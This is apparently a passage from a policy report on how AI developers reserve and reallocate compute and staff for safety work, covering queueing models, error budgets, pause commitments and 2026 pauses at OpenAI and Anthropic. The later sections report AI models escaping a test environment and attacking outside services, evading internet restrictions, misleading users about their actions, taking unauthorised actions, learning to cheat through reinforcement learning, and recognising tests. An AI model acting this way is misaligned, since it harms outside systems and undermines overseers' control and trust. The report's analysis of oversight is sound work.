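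When two Apache projects got ahead of their backlogs for a sustained period, the median time for a critical item fell from 47 days to 15 in one and from 277 to 71 in the other. Two projects are weak evidence, but they suggest that an overloaded team may gain as much from accepting less work as from ranking it better.

Stucke calculated how long critical items at Apache would take on average with a reserved lane, a fixed share of total capacity used only for them. They actually took 265 days.

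| Share of capacity reserved | How full the lane is | Estimated average time for a critical item |
|---|---|---|
| 19.7% | 90% | 640 days |
| 25.4% | 70% | 137.5 days |
| 35.5% | 50% | 46.7 days |

The smallest lane would have been much worse than no lane. Reserving less than six percentage points more would have cut the estimated time by almost four fifths. An organisation that reserves only a little capacity for urgent work, and then sends all urgent work there, may therefore delay that work.

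The estimate of 46.7 days is too optimistic. Stucke puts the average repair at 123 days even without a queue, so a critical item should take at least about that long. The estimate is lower because the model treats the lane as one very fast worker who finishes an average item in about eight days, but fifteen people can rarely complete one repair fifteen times as fast as one person. The warning about the smallest lane doesn't depend on this assumption, since separate workers who are busy 90% of the time would also build up long queues.

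The calculation also assumes that anyone can repair anything. When Stucke allowed each owner to reserve at most a quarter of its own capacity, only 49.5% of Apache's critical items went to an owner with enough reserved capacity. Letting owners with overlapping staff help one another raised this share to just 53.1%, because three quarters of owners had no suitable helper. In a separate sample of Red Hat's projects, the share rose similarly, from 51.4% to 55.2%.

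At Qt, another software project, helping raised the share from 12.8% to 98.1%. At the database project MariaDB, every owner had a suitable helper, but the helpers had no time to spare, so the share stayed at 14.2%. A company that plans to lend testers between teams should check that the testers have the right skills and that their own teams can spare them.

### Why a nearly full lane fails

Suppose a team can clear an average of 10 items a week, handles them one at a time in order of arrival, and can't predict when items will arrive or how long each will take. In the standard model of such a queue, an item takes an average of 1/(10 − a) weeks from arrival to completion, where a is the average number of arrivals per week.

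| Arrivals per week | Share of time the team is busy | Average time per item | Average number of items present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 weeks | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 weeks | 99 |

The queue grows because the team can't save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one. Suppose the team can handle 10 items a week and 10 extra items arrive at once. With 8 normal arrivals a week, it has room for 2 more and clears the extra items in about five weeks. With 9.5, it needs about twenty weeks, and another busy period will probably come before then. With 10 or more, the backlog keeps growing.

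Waits grow longer when items take different amounts of time. If every item took the same time, the average wait at 9.5 arrivals would be about one week instead of two. Apache's repair times vary so much that, in Stucke's model, an item in a lane that is 70% full waits about eleven times as long as the work on it takes, compared with 2.3 times in the simple queue. Investigations of AI models probably vary a great deal in length too, since some escapes from a test environment may have an obvious cause while others may take weeks to explain.

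Warnings also tend to arrive in clusters, as when Anthropic found breaches of its own after the one at Hugging Face. The formula assumes that arrivals are independent, so it underestimates the slack such a team needs.

Filling a reserved team's idle time with more work slows its response to urgent warnings. If a team that is idle for a fifth of its time goes from 8 items a week to 9.5, it gets 19% more work done, but each item takes four times as long to complete. An urgent warning would then join a queue of 19 items.

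### Idle reserve or interruption

Interrupting jobs usually takes much less chip time from other work than keeping an idle reserve. Suppose a company needs 1,000 chips for two days in each of 12 emergencies a year. Keeping them in reserve all year would take up 8.76 million chip-hours. If the company instead interrupts small jobs when it needs the chips, it displaces 576,000 chip-hours of work and loses another 9,000 through the interruptions, for a total of about 7% of the chip-hours in the reserve.

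Keeping a reserve of chips idle makes sense only if minutes matter or if interrupting other jobs might fail, for example because nobody has tested whether the stopped jobs can resume. San Diego's arrangement avoids most of the waste by letting interruptible work run on the reserved machine. Urgent users must still be able to rely on getting the machine back, even when its current users object.

The comparison is different for testers, who can't save their state. A tester who leaves a half-finished study has to hand over its urgent parts and later work out where it stood. If each interruption takes up three working days, 12 a year take up 36. Reserving a fifth of the tester's 220-day working year sets aside 44 days, some of which emergencies will use anyway. The three days are an assumption, but the two amounts of time are at least similar, and a tester with free time can start at once.

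A company should therefore plan to free up chips by interrupting the jobs running on them, but keep some testers in reserve. In quiet weeks, the reserved testers can repair test environments and practise moving jobs, because they can drop both tasks as soon as a warning arrives.

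## Rules fixed in advance and the power to invoke them

A company that can free its chips in minutes and keeps some testers in reserve still needs somebody with the authority to use them. It can let its leaders decide each case, or it can write a rule before any risk signal appears and give somebody the power to enforce it.

### Why a company might bind itself

In an earlier example, moving capacity would cost $100 million and halve a $2 billion loss, so it was worth doing if the probability of the loss was above 10%. That calculation counts everybody's losses. If the company would bear only a quarter of them, the move would save the company only $250 million, and its threshold is 40%. Between 10% and 40%, moving capacity is worthwhile for society but not for the company. Its leaders may sincerely accept the 10% threshold in a quiet year, when they don't yet know which product they would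 have to delay, but they will find it harder to accept two weeks before a launch.

In 1977, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave another reason for fixing rules in advance. A government may announce that it will never pay to protect houses on a flood plain, but people will build there anyway if they expect it to give in once the houses are up. Engineers who expect their leaders to make an exception have the same reason to take risks. A credible rule can therefore change behaviour before anyone invokes it.

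Fixing rules in advance reduces flexibility. People who write a trigger today can include only the dangers they have thought of, and the rule may later force them to stop harmless work.

### Error budgets

Google uses a rule of this kind to settle a standing dispute between product developers and site reliability engineers, who keep the services running. It judges the developers largely by how fast they release new features and the reliability engineers by how rarely the services fail. The reliability engineers therefore have a reason to resist changes. Google's *Embracing Risk* explains that such teams usually find an informal balance, but can rarely prove that it reflects more than the engineers' negotiating skills.

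The two groups therefore agree on a target in advance. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, the other 0.1% is the error budget. It allows 1,000 failures per million requests, or about 40 minutes of complete failure in four weeks. A monitoring system counts the failures, so neither group supplies the figure.

Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, gives a rule for an imaginary online game. When the service has exceeded its error budget for the previous four weeks, the team stops all releases except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs. Releases resume when the service is back within its target. The freeze directly reduces the risk of outages, because changes cause roughly 70% of them.

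Moving staff is a separate step in this policy. Developers must switch from new features to reliability if, for instance, their own code or a procedural error put them over budget. If the company's whole network failed, they may keep writing features but can't release them yet. Even before the budget runs out, the team must write a review and make at least one top-priority repair after any single incident that uses more than a fifth of the budget (about eight minutes of complete failure).

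Google acknowledges that the rule works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches. If the two sides disagree about the calculation or the required response, the chief technology officer decides. When the budget is nearly used up, developers themselves tend to ask for more testing because they don't want a freeze to block their next launch. But a team that has trouble launching can choose a looser target. That is acceptable when the harm is a game that won't load, but much less so when the target protects strangers from a dangerous product.

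Another version of the rule gives more weight to the cause of a failure. *Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) tests such a policy on invented cases. Reliability engineers block releases when the service has used up its 30-day budget and nobody has found the cause. If the service also uses up its 90-day budget, they ask executives for more developers.

In one of these cases, half of all requests fail for an hour, which uses 70% of a 30-day error budget, and routine errors use the rest. Releases still continue if the engineers have found the cause and think a repeat is unlikely, whereas under Thurgood's policy they would have stopped.

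A trigger that tolerates brief failures can react late to a slow one. In another case, the failure rate rises slowly to 0.15%, and the service exhausts its 30-day budget after 20 days. Two developers and a reliability engineer make the problem their first priority only then. By that time the first repairs have failed, and the team can no longer undo two weeks of daily releases.

### Ending a freeze, and overriding it

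How long a freeze lasts depends on the period over which the team counts failures. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, compare calendar months with a rolling window. A team that counts by calendar month has to stop for the whole month if it overspends on the first day, but may not have to stop at all if it overspends on the 28th, although its users have suffered just as much. They prefer the rolling window, in which each bad day drops out after 30 days. If a service is 20 minutes over budget and the two oldest days in the window contain 15 and 5 minutes of failure, it will be back within budget in two days as long as nothing else fails. In practice, teams wait until they have regained about a fifth of the budget, so that the next small failure doesn't start another freeze. Hospitals that close extra beds only when occupancy falls to 70% leave a gap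 for the same reason.

A freeze can also cause problems when it ends, because any features that developers wrote in the meantime reach users all at once. Google expects an unusually high number of failures in the week after a holiday freeze. Hilton and colleagues therefore treat a freeze as a last resort and suggest milder steps first. A team that normally spends 5% of its time on reliability could agree to spend 50% while the service is below target. In a team of 20, that moves the equivalent of nine people to reliability work without stopping any release.

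Sometimes a company badly needs to release a feature during a freeze, for example before a large conference. It can give its product managers a "silver bullet", a right to override the freeze in very rare cases. Each use counts as a failure, and they have to investigate how it came about.

### Microsoft's halt of Windows development

Microsoft moved far more people in 2002, on its leaders' orders and without any such rule. The Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through computers running its software in 2001, and late that year its security staff concluded that the next versions of Windows needed more work. One to two thousand people finishing another Microsoft product had just stopped everything else to look for security flaws, which gave the staff a recent model.

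Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, described what followed to Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. Senior managers approved a plan in December. In the last week of January, about four people trained 8,500 others in ten sessions. On 1 February, everybody who worked on Windows stopped ordinary development. They worked out how an attacker might get in, reviewed code, attacked their own product and looked for features they could switch off. An individual developer had to sign off on every file. Sample code had the highest priority because customers copy it into their own programs.

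Cherry (2002) reported at the time, in *Security Coding Halt, New Hires*, a one-month suspension of coding at Microsoft. That July, the company's chairman, Bill Gates (2002), told customers in an email titled *Trustworthy Computing* that the halt had taken nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost more than $100 million. Microsoft (2003) later said that it had lasted more than two months and that more than 11,000 people had been trained. The company's teams for Office, SQL Server, Exchange and other products held their own halts of one to two months, staggered between March and the summer.

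The $100 million comes to about $11,800 for each of the 8,500 engineers, or two months' pay at roughly $70,000 a year, so it probably covers little more than wages. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows Server 2003 Gets First Patch* (2003), Microsoft put the whole security review of Windows Server 2003 at $200 million and said it had delayed the release by about a year. Most of the delay must have come after the halt, while engineers made and tested the changes they had decided on. A company that budgets only for the weeks of the stoppage will underestimate the displaced work.

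The results looked good. According to a Microsoft engineer's blog, Windows Server 2003 needed 9 security bulletins rated critical or important in its first 320 days on sale, compared with 40 for Windows 2000. Bulletins for SQL Server fell from 13 in the 15 months before its update to 3 in the 15 months after. Neowin's *Windows Server 2003 Security Record Questioned* reports an analyst's objection that he counted the Windows bulletins differently. Microsoft also had no formal severity ratings when Windows 2000 came out, so it had to rate the Windows 2000 bulletins afterwards.

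Even if the counts are right, they don't isolate the effect of the halt, because Microsoft also switched off many features by default and did a separate security review before release. In *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, Lipner and Howard (2005) called the results encouraging but thought it too early for firm conclusions.

Lipner and Howard also write that the halts disrupted plans and schedules, and would have been much harder without active support from top management. During the halts, Microsoft did in a few weeks work that should have been spread throughout development. It then turned its leaders' decision into a standing rule that made this work compulsory for most of its software, and had a central security team review each product before release.

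The priority behind the rule still depended on Microsoft's leaders. In 2024, after hackers had broken into the company's systems, a US government review board concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos" of putting security ahead of new features, GeekWire reported, and urged it to return to that priority.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI promised a share of its compute in advance. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a team, led by Jan Leike and cofounder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem, and expected many other teams to contribute.

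Ten months later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team of about 25. Six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it had never received close to the promised 20% (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*). The team got its compute from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra chips between budgets, senior managers routinely refused. Most of the sources said access became harder after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence. One said the shortage had existed from the start.

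According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker later reported that the team received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune, but it told US senators in a 2024 letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and that the company was upholding it.

The wording makes this dispute hard to settle. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. The 20% was also a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which becomes a smaller fraction of the company's total compute as that total grows. The table shows the share of each year's compute that the three readings would require, assuming for illustration that the base was 100 units a year and that OpenAI's total compute triples every year.

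| Year | Total compute | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1 unit for three years, then 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% |

On the last reading, a team that got 1% in its first year had received everything it was due. The four-year period also runs until July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep the literal promise. But the testimony is strong evidence that the pledge gave the team no power. A manager could refuse the team's requests without breaking any stated quota, and the team had nobody outside management to appeal to.

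### Promises to pause

AI companies' current safety policies mostly commit them to halting a model's release or development, and leave open how much capacity they would then move. Of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon, xAI and Naver had conditions only for halting release, so under their policies a model whose release has stopped may still be in training or in use by employees.

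The people who would order a pause are usually also responsible for the company's revenue. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision after advice from the Safety Advisory Group, though a board committee can reverse it. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 gave the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Google's arrangement differs from both because engineers who don't run the product can stop its releases. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity is closer to Google's arrangement, but it covers only individual incidents.

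Anthropic narrowed its promise in February 2026. Under the revised policy, it will delay development and release as needed to keep catastrophic risk down, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*).

A serious argument for this condition is that a company that stops while an equally capable and less careful rival continues may give up its influence without making anybody safer. The study of risk ceilings described earlier likewise found that a useful pause has to fit within the developer's lead. But only one company at a time can have a significant lead over every rival, so if all the leading companies adopted this clause, it would bind at most one of them. If the top two were level, it would bind neither, which is when each is under the most pressure to hurry. Anthropic also judges for itself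 whether it has a lead, and the quoted sentence doesn't specify how many months ahead it must be.

### Clauses about competitors

Several policies also let a company weaken its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found explicit or implicit provisions like this in at least six of thirteen policies. The table gives the clearest examples.

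| Policy | When the company may relax | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe | Only in consultation with government authorities |
| Anthropic, October 2024 and May 2025 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic would call for US regulation |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer's model has high or critical capability without comparable safeguards | No meaningful increase in overall risk; OpenAI stays more protective than the rival and announces the change |
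| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security have similar capabilities | Applies to security levels |

Meta's condition that a model must "uniquely enable" a catastrophe has a similar effect. Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools already available, which may include rivals' models.

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if criminals can use another that is just as capable. The argument is most convincing for a single determined attacker, who needs only one model. It fails for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad health advice. If a rival's poorly protected model has 50 million users and a company with 500 million users relaxes its own safeguards, the number of people exposed rises from 50 million to 550 million.

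The company also has to know how capable the rival's model is and how good its safeguards are. Williams and colleagues point out that companies have trouble assessing even their own models, and that a developer may keep some safeguards secret. Errors in these estimates can accumulate. If, in each round, two companies underestimate each other's safeguards by 10% and lower their own to match, both will have less than half their original protection after seven rounds, even if they act in good faith. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival prevents this only if OpenAI's estimate of the rival is right.

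This reasoning would look odd in other industries. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. But the airline regulator can ground the competitor, while AI companies in 2025 mostly had only one another's promises to rely on.

### Fixed rules against discretion

People can obey a fixed rule and still defeat its purpose. A team can blame an outage on someone else, or postpone a risky release until its error budget resets the next month. Anthropic's former rule required new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, so a 3.9-fold rise would not have triggered them. People acting in good faith can also encounter dangers that a rule doesn't cover. In 2002 no existing trigger would have required Microsoft to stop work on Windows, and a Microsoft employee argues in an article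 that a large software company makes big changes only when the boss orders them.

Discretion avoids these problems if leaders judge well and want what is best for everybody. OpenAI's alignment team had to compete for chips in every quarterly budget, and it became less able to get them even though the company had publicly called its work critical.

The $100 million example allows a rough comparison between a fixed rule and leaders' discretion. Suppose the same trigger fires for strong signals, which carry a 20% chance of the $2 billion loss, and for weak ones, which carry a 5% chance. Moving capacity gains $100 million on average after a strong signal and loses $50 million after a weak one. Perfect leaders would move capacity only after strong signals. Leaders whose company bears a quarter of the loss would wait for a probability of 40%, so they would never move it. A rule that always moves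 capacity does better than these leaders if more than a third of the signals are strong. If only a fifth are strong, the rule loses an average of $20 million per signal, and leaving the decision to these leaders would be better.

A limited right to override the rule, like Google's silver bullet, has some of the advantages of both. If five of ten signals are strong, always moving capacity gains the company $250 million. Leaders who may cancel two moves can raise this to $350 million by cancelling those for two weak signals. If they give in to commercial pressure and cancel the moves for two strong signals instead, the company still gains $50 million. The limit should apply only to decisions not to move capacity, because leaders need no special permission to move it when the rule doesn't require it.

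### What would make a promise checkable

OpenAI's pledge lacked an agreed unit, a schedule and a definition of the work that counted. A company could instead promise to devote at least 5% of its chip-hours each quarter to named kinds of safety research. It would have to weight the hours by each chip's speed, since otherwise it could meet the quota with old hardware. It would also have to state whether the 5% is a share of its current compute or of its compute at some earlier date.

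Most of the records for such a check already exist, because the software that assigns jobs to chips has to track who is using them. An outside auditor could draw 300 jobs at random from those labelled as safety research and check what each one did. If all 300 were correctly labelled, the auditor could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of all such labels were wrong. The auditor should also see the requests that managers refused, because a team that never uses its full quota may not need it or may have stopped asking.

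Somebody also has to act if the company falls short. Under an error budget, releases stop once the budget is spent. Unless a law already sets a minimum for safety research and a penalty for missing it, a developer could similarly promise to move chips from its largest training run to safety research until it has made up the shortfall.

Promises to pause are harder to check, since outsiders rarely know when a company received a signal. The company could record the date of every signal that met its trigger, what it decided and who decided, and show the list to an auditor even when the details are too dangerous to publish. If it reserves the right to continue when it has no significant lead, it should state beforehand how many months count as significant and who will estimate the lead. Before relaxing its commitments under a competitor clause, it could publish its assessment of the rival so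 that the rival can correct mistakes.

An auditor who checks only quantities can miss a failure. A team can fill its quota with useless jobs, and a company can pause a training run for a week without assigning anybody to investigate the signal. Auditors would therefore have to read some of the research and ask who worked on the problem during the pause.

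## What OpenAI and Anthropic moved in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed training and moved people and compute to security, monitoring and alignment. OpenAI acted after an accident and a worrying test result. Anthropic paused some training in the summer after its own accidents. In the autumn it delayed another training run, although it said that nothing had gone wrong.

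### OpenAI's two signals

In July, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that Astra, which it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability. It based this on tests from the previous few days.

Each signal made the other more serious. The breach showed that OpenAI's models might attack outside systems to do well in a test, and the August results showed that Astra, a newer model that had no part in the breach, might be far better at such attacks. If Astra had the same tendency, it could do much more damage.

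OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines the Critical level, so OpenAI had a trigger ready for the second signal. It was less prepared for the breach. It had concentrated its monitoring on agents in internal use and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. Later tests suggested that the safeguards on its customer products would have prevented the breach, but OpenAI had apparently not applied them to this part of its research.

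### What stopped and what continued

OpenAI first stopped inference with its strongest models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to execute code, then reviewed workloads one at a time to decide which could resume. While the cause was unclear, stopping all these runs was safer than leaving them running while searching for the dangerous ones, and it displaced little work where harmless runs resumed quickly.

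OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and training strengthens the behavior that earns a high score. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies saw this stage of training as a source of the problem, since a model can learn that cheating or taking a harmful shortcut also earns a high score. Pausing it kept the models from becoming more prone to such behavior and reduced the number of partly trained models using tools.

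The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to check the new safeguards. Other research and work on customer products also continued. From 7 August, OpenAI also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, many workloads still had to be moved to better-protected environments.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment workloads first. In an invented example, 60 workloads are waiting, including 12 for safety work, and engineers can move 10 a week. In random order, a safety workload waits about three weeks on average. If the safety workloads go first, investigators get their machines back in about four days on average, and the other workloads wait 3.6 weeks, about four days longer than in random order.

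In its August and September posts, OpenAI did not say how much compute or how many staff it had moved. It wrote only that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The posts therefore don't show whether safety research received more compute than before or lost less compute than capability research did.

### The price of watching

The pause was temporary, but OpenAI presents the monitoring as a continuing requirement. The monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest released model at the time. For Astra, it covers all inference with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference it covers, but this varies widely between workloads.

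If work needs 100 units of inference, monitoring raises the total to 120, so the same chips do a sixth less of it. Over twelve weeks, the loss equals two weeks' work, as much as the pause displaced. The loss is smaller for reinforcement learning as a whole, because it also uses compute to adjust the model.

OpenAI's rule is to pause any activity whose top-priority alert its teams cannot clear within 30 minutes, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. Suppose a pause stops 1,000 chips for four hours, displacing $12,000 of computing at $3 per chip-hour. If the pause would halve a $10 million loss, it is justified under the cost–loss rule when the probability of that loss is above 0.24%. One real danger in about 400 alerts would therefore be enough to justify OpenAI's rule.

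The rule may still be slow. The alert may take another 30 minutes to reach the teams, so an agent could continue for an hour. Nolan describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's own wording leaves it to people. Anthropic's system blocks an apparent escape attempt immediately, ends the task and alerts a human. A false alarm then wastes one task, which is a small loss compared with the benefit of stopping a real escape earlier.

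### Why OpenAI resumed

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after putting its new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. The condition for restarting was therefore that the company had installed certain controls. Outsiders could not see how well those controls worked.

OpenAI published some test results for Astra. It built one test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the breach, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in customer products, tried this 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests that used tricks to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol.

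The drop from 56% to zero is too large to be chance in any sizeable test series. But OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran, and even zero in 100 independent tests would leave an upper bound of about 3% on the true rate. Astra may also have recognised some of the tests, since OpenAI later found that it often recognised when it was being tested.

A more basic limitation is that the restarted run was for future versions of Astra. Good results for the current version are only indirect evidence about versions with much more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that had caused concern. The best reason to restart was therefore the new isolation and monitoring, which could limit the harm if a later version behaved worse.

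### Astra's release and the September halt

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, initially giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking abilities. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, reports that GPT-6 Sol and Luna followed later that month. An improved GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October.

Around the time Sol and Luna came out, OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models again. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, an agent had found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI had tightened such restrictions before resuming in August, but they still had a gap. The incident was much less serious than the July breach, which suggests that OpenAI was now reacting to weaker signals.

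On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and said this was separate from the halt in training. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also continued with tasks when it should have asked, and used outside services when that could be risky. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and completing complex work alone, and it gave up less easily. Jain described a trade-off between a model that keeps going when a task gets hard and one that respects its limits.

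The cancellation is good evidence that the release tests had some influence over releases, since it came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company has often presented new products. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reports that OpenAI gave no new date. OpenAI hopes to reuse the underlying model, so it may have lost mainly the later stages of training.

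OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so it had presumably resumed work on its strongest models by then. On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They gave no amount in the passages the article reports.

### Anthropic's pause and its later delay

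In a summer pause similar to OpenAI's, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that became known in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had begun moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before these incidents.

Dario Amodei announced the second move on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns by predicting text. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic also delayed the full internal use of one model. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to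 improve safety* (CNN, 2026) reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

In the preceding months, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the first group came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. If neither group included any of the 150 product engineers, Anthropic moved about 300 people in 2026.

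Which teams people leave matters as much as how many people move. Moving an engineer from pretraining to security slows capability research even if no chips are reassigned. The delay probably also made these people easier to spare, because a huge training run needs constant attention.

Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That took a lot of work, but without a breakdown by severity, it's unclear how much safer the company became or how many issues remain. Two teams could estimate the number remaining by searching the same systems independently. If one finds 900 issues, the other finds 1,000, and 600 appear on both lists, the total is probably about 1,500, of which about 200 are still undiscovered. Teams that search with the same AI model would tend to miss the same issues, so their estimate would be too low.

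News accounts of the delay give numbers for staff but none for chips. Anthropic had more customer demand than it could serve and had to pay for much of its compute regardless, so it probably didn't leave the chips idle. It could have used them for customers, for safety research, or for other capability research, since smaller research projects continued. If those projects cut two weeks from the next model's training, a six-week delay would slow Anthropic by only four weeks.

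### What served as the trigger

Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents", nor to a credible concern that one had occurred. But in his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his first reason for slowing down was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Such acceleration is a risk signal in the sense used here, because safeguards may not keep up with it. It applies to every model and every month, however, so it does not explain why Anthropic stopped this particular run.

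On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The published report also came too late to have prompted the delay, which Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the newsletter Tech Trenches. Anthropic may have known some of the results earlier, but nothing in these accounts shows that they prompted the decision.

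The most plausible trigger is the planned start of the run. Anthropic was about to create a more valuable model and decided that its protection against theft and its alignment methods were not good enough. Many engineering projects have similar checkpoints, where work proceeds only when the conditions for the next stage are met, even if no accident has happened.

The timing also made switching less disruptive, because before pretraining starts there is no run to interrupt and no computation to lose. American vaccine makers were in a similar position in March 1976, when they had just finished making the seasonal vaccine. Security improvements are also most valuable at this point, since a company cannot recover a model's weights once someone has copied them.

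Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its progress by January is unsatisfactory, but the published accounts include no measure of satisfactory progress, which makes this checkpoint less reliable. The leaders who will decide whether to start the run will also decide whether the condition has been met. Anthropic also did not explain why it chose six weeks, which may be the time required for the security work or the longest delay the company thought it could accept.

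### The 14-day wait

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research on making later models more capable. The wait applies to models that advance the frontier and starts when training finishes. Safety and security researchers may use the model during this time if Anthropic has confirmed that it is safe for internal use. The wait is meant to give people time to study a model before it is used to build its successor.

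The 14-day wait slows capability research only slightly, because the previous model remains available. If the new model makes research 10% faster, capability researchers lose about a day and a half of work. During the wait, safety researchers have a better research tool than the capability teams, without needing extra chips.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference between that and a 14-day wait becomes important if AI systems ever build their own successors quickly. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year, while 60 to 90 days would allow only four to six. Fourteen days is enough for automated tests and a first look at the results, but Anthropic gives outside reviewers 30 days just to comment on a finished Risk Report.

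The rule also depends on the fuzzy boundary between capability and safety research, which Anthropic draws for itself.

### The two moves compared

The table compares OpenAI's first slowdown with Anthropic's autumn delay.

| | OpenAI, July to September | Anthropic, November to January |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach by its own models, then signs of Critical hacking ability in Astra | Apparently the planned start of a training run that Anthropic thought it could not yet protect well enough |
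| Size | Two weeks for reinforcement learning on models meant for release, longer for the largest run | At least six weeks for one pretraining run; dozens of staff, then more than 100 others |
| Source of the capacity | Reinforcement learning and other research with the strongest models | The delayed run, and staff mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference |
| Known cost | About 20% on top of monitored inference, plus delayed research | Six weeks of delay to the next model |
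| Release condition | New safety and security requirements in place | Anthropic satisfied with its safety and security progress |

The companies stopped different stages of training because they feared different harms. A model in reinforcement learning can act through its tools during training, so OpenAI already faced a danger that grew with each day of training. During pretraining a model only predicts text, so the main dangers are that somebody steals it or that it behaves badly later. Anthropic could deal with both before the run began.

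Six weeks is a considerable delay for this industry. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports Amodei's point that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of their main Chinese competitors. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, but less than a quarter of a six-month one.

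### Why they did not stop for longer

Amodei considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely if they take enough care. He also wants Anthropic to stay near the front, because he thinks competitors are more likely to copy a leading company's safety practices. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

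Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He wrote that people will need powerful AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). Under the cost–loss rule, losing that protection would count as part of the cost of a pause. But he warned against using this argument as an excuse for recklessness. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

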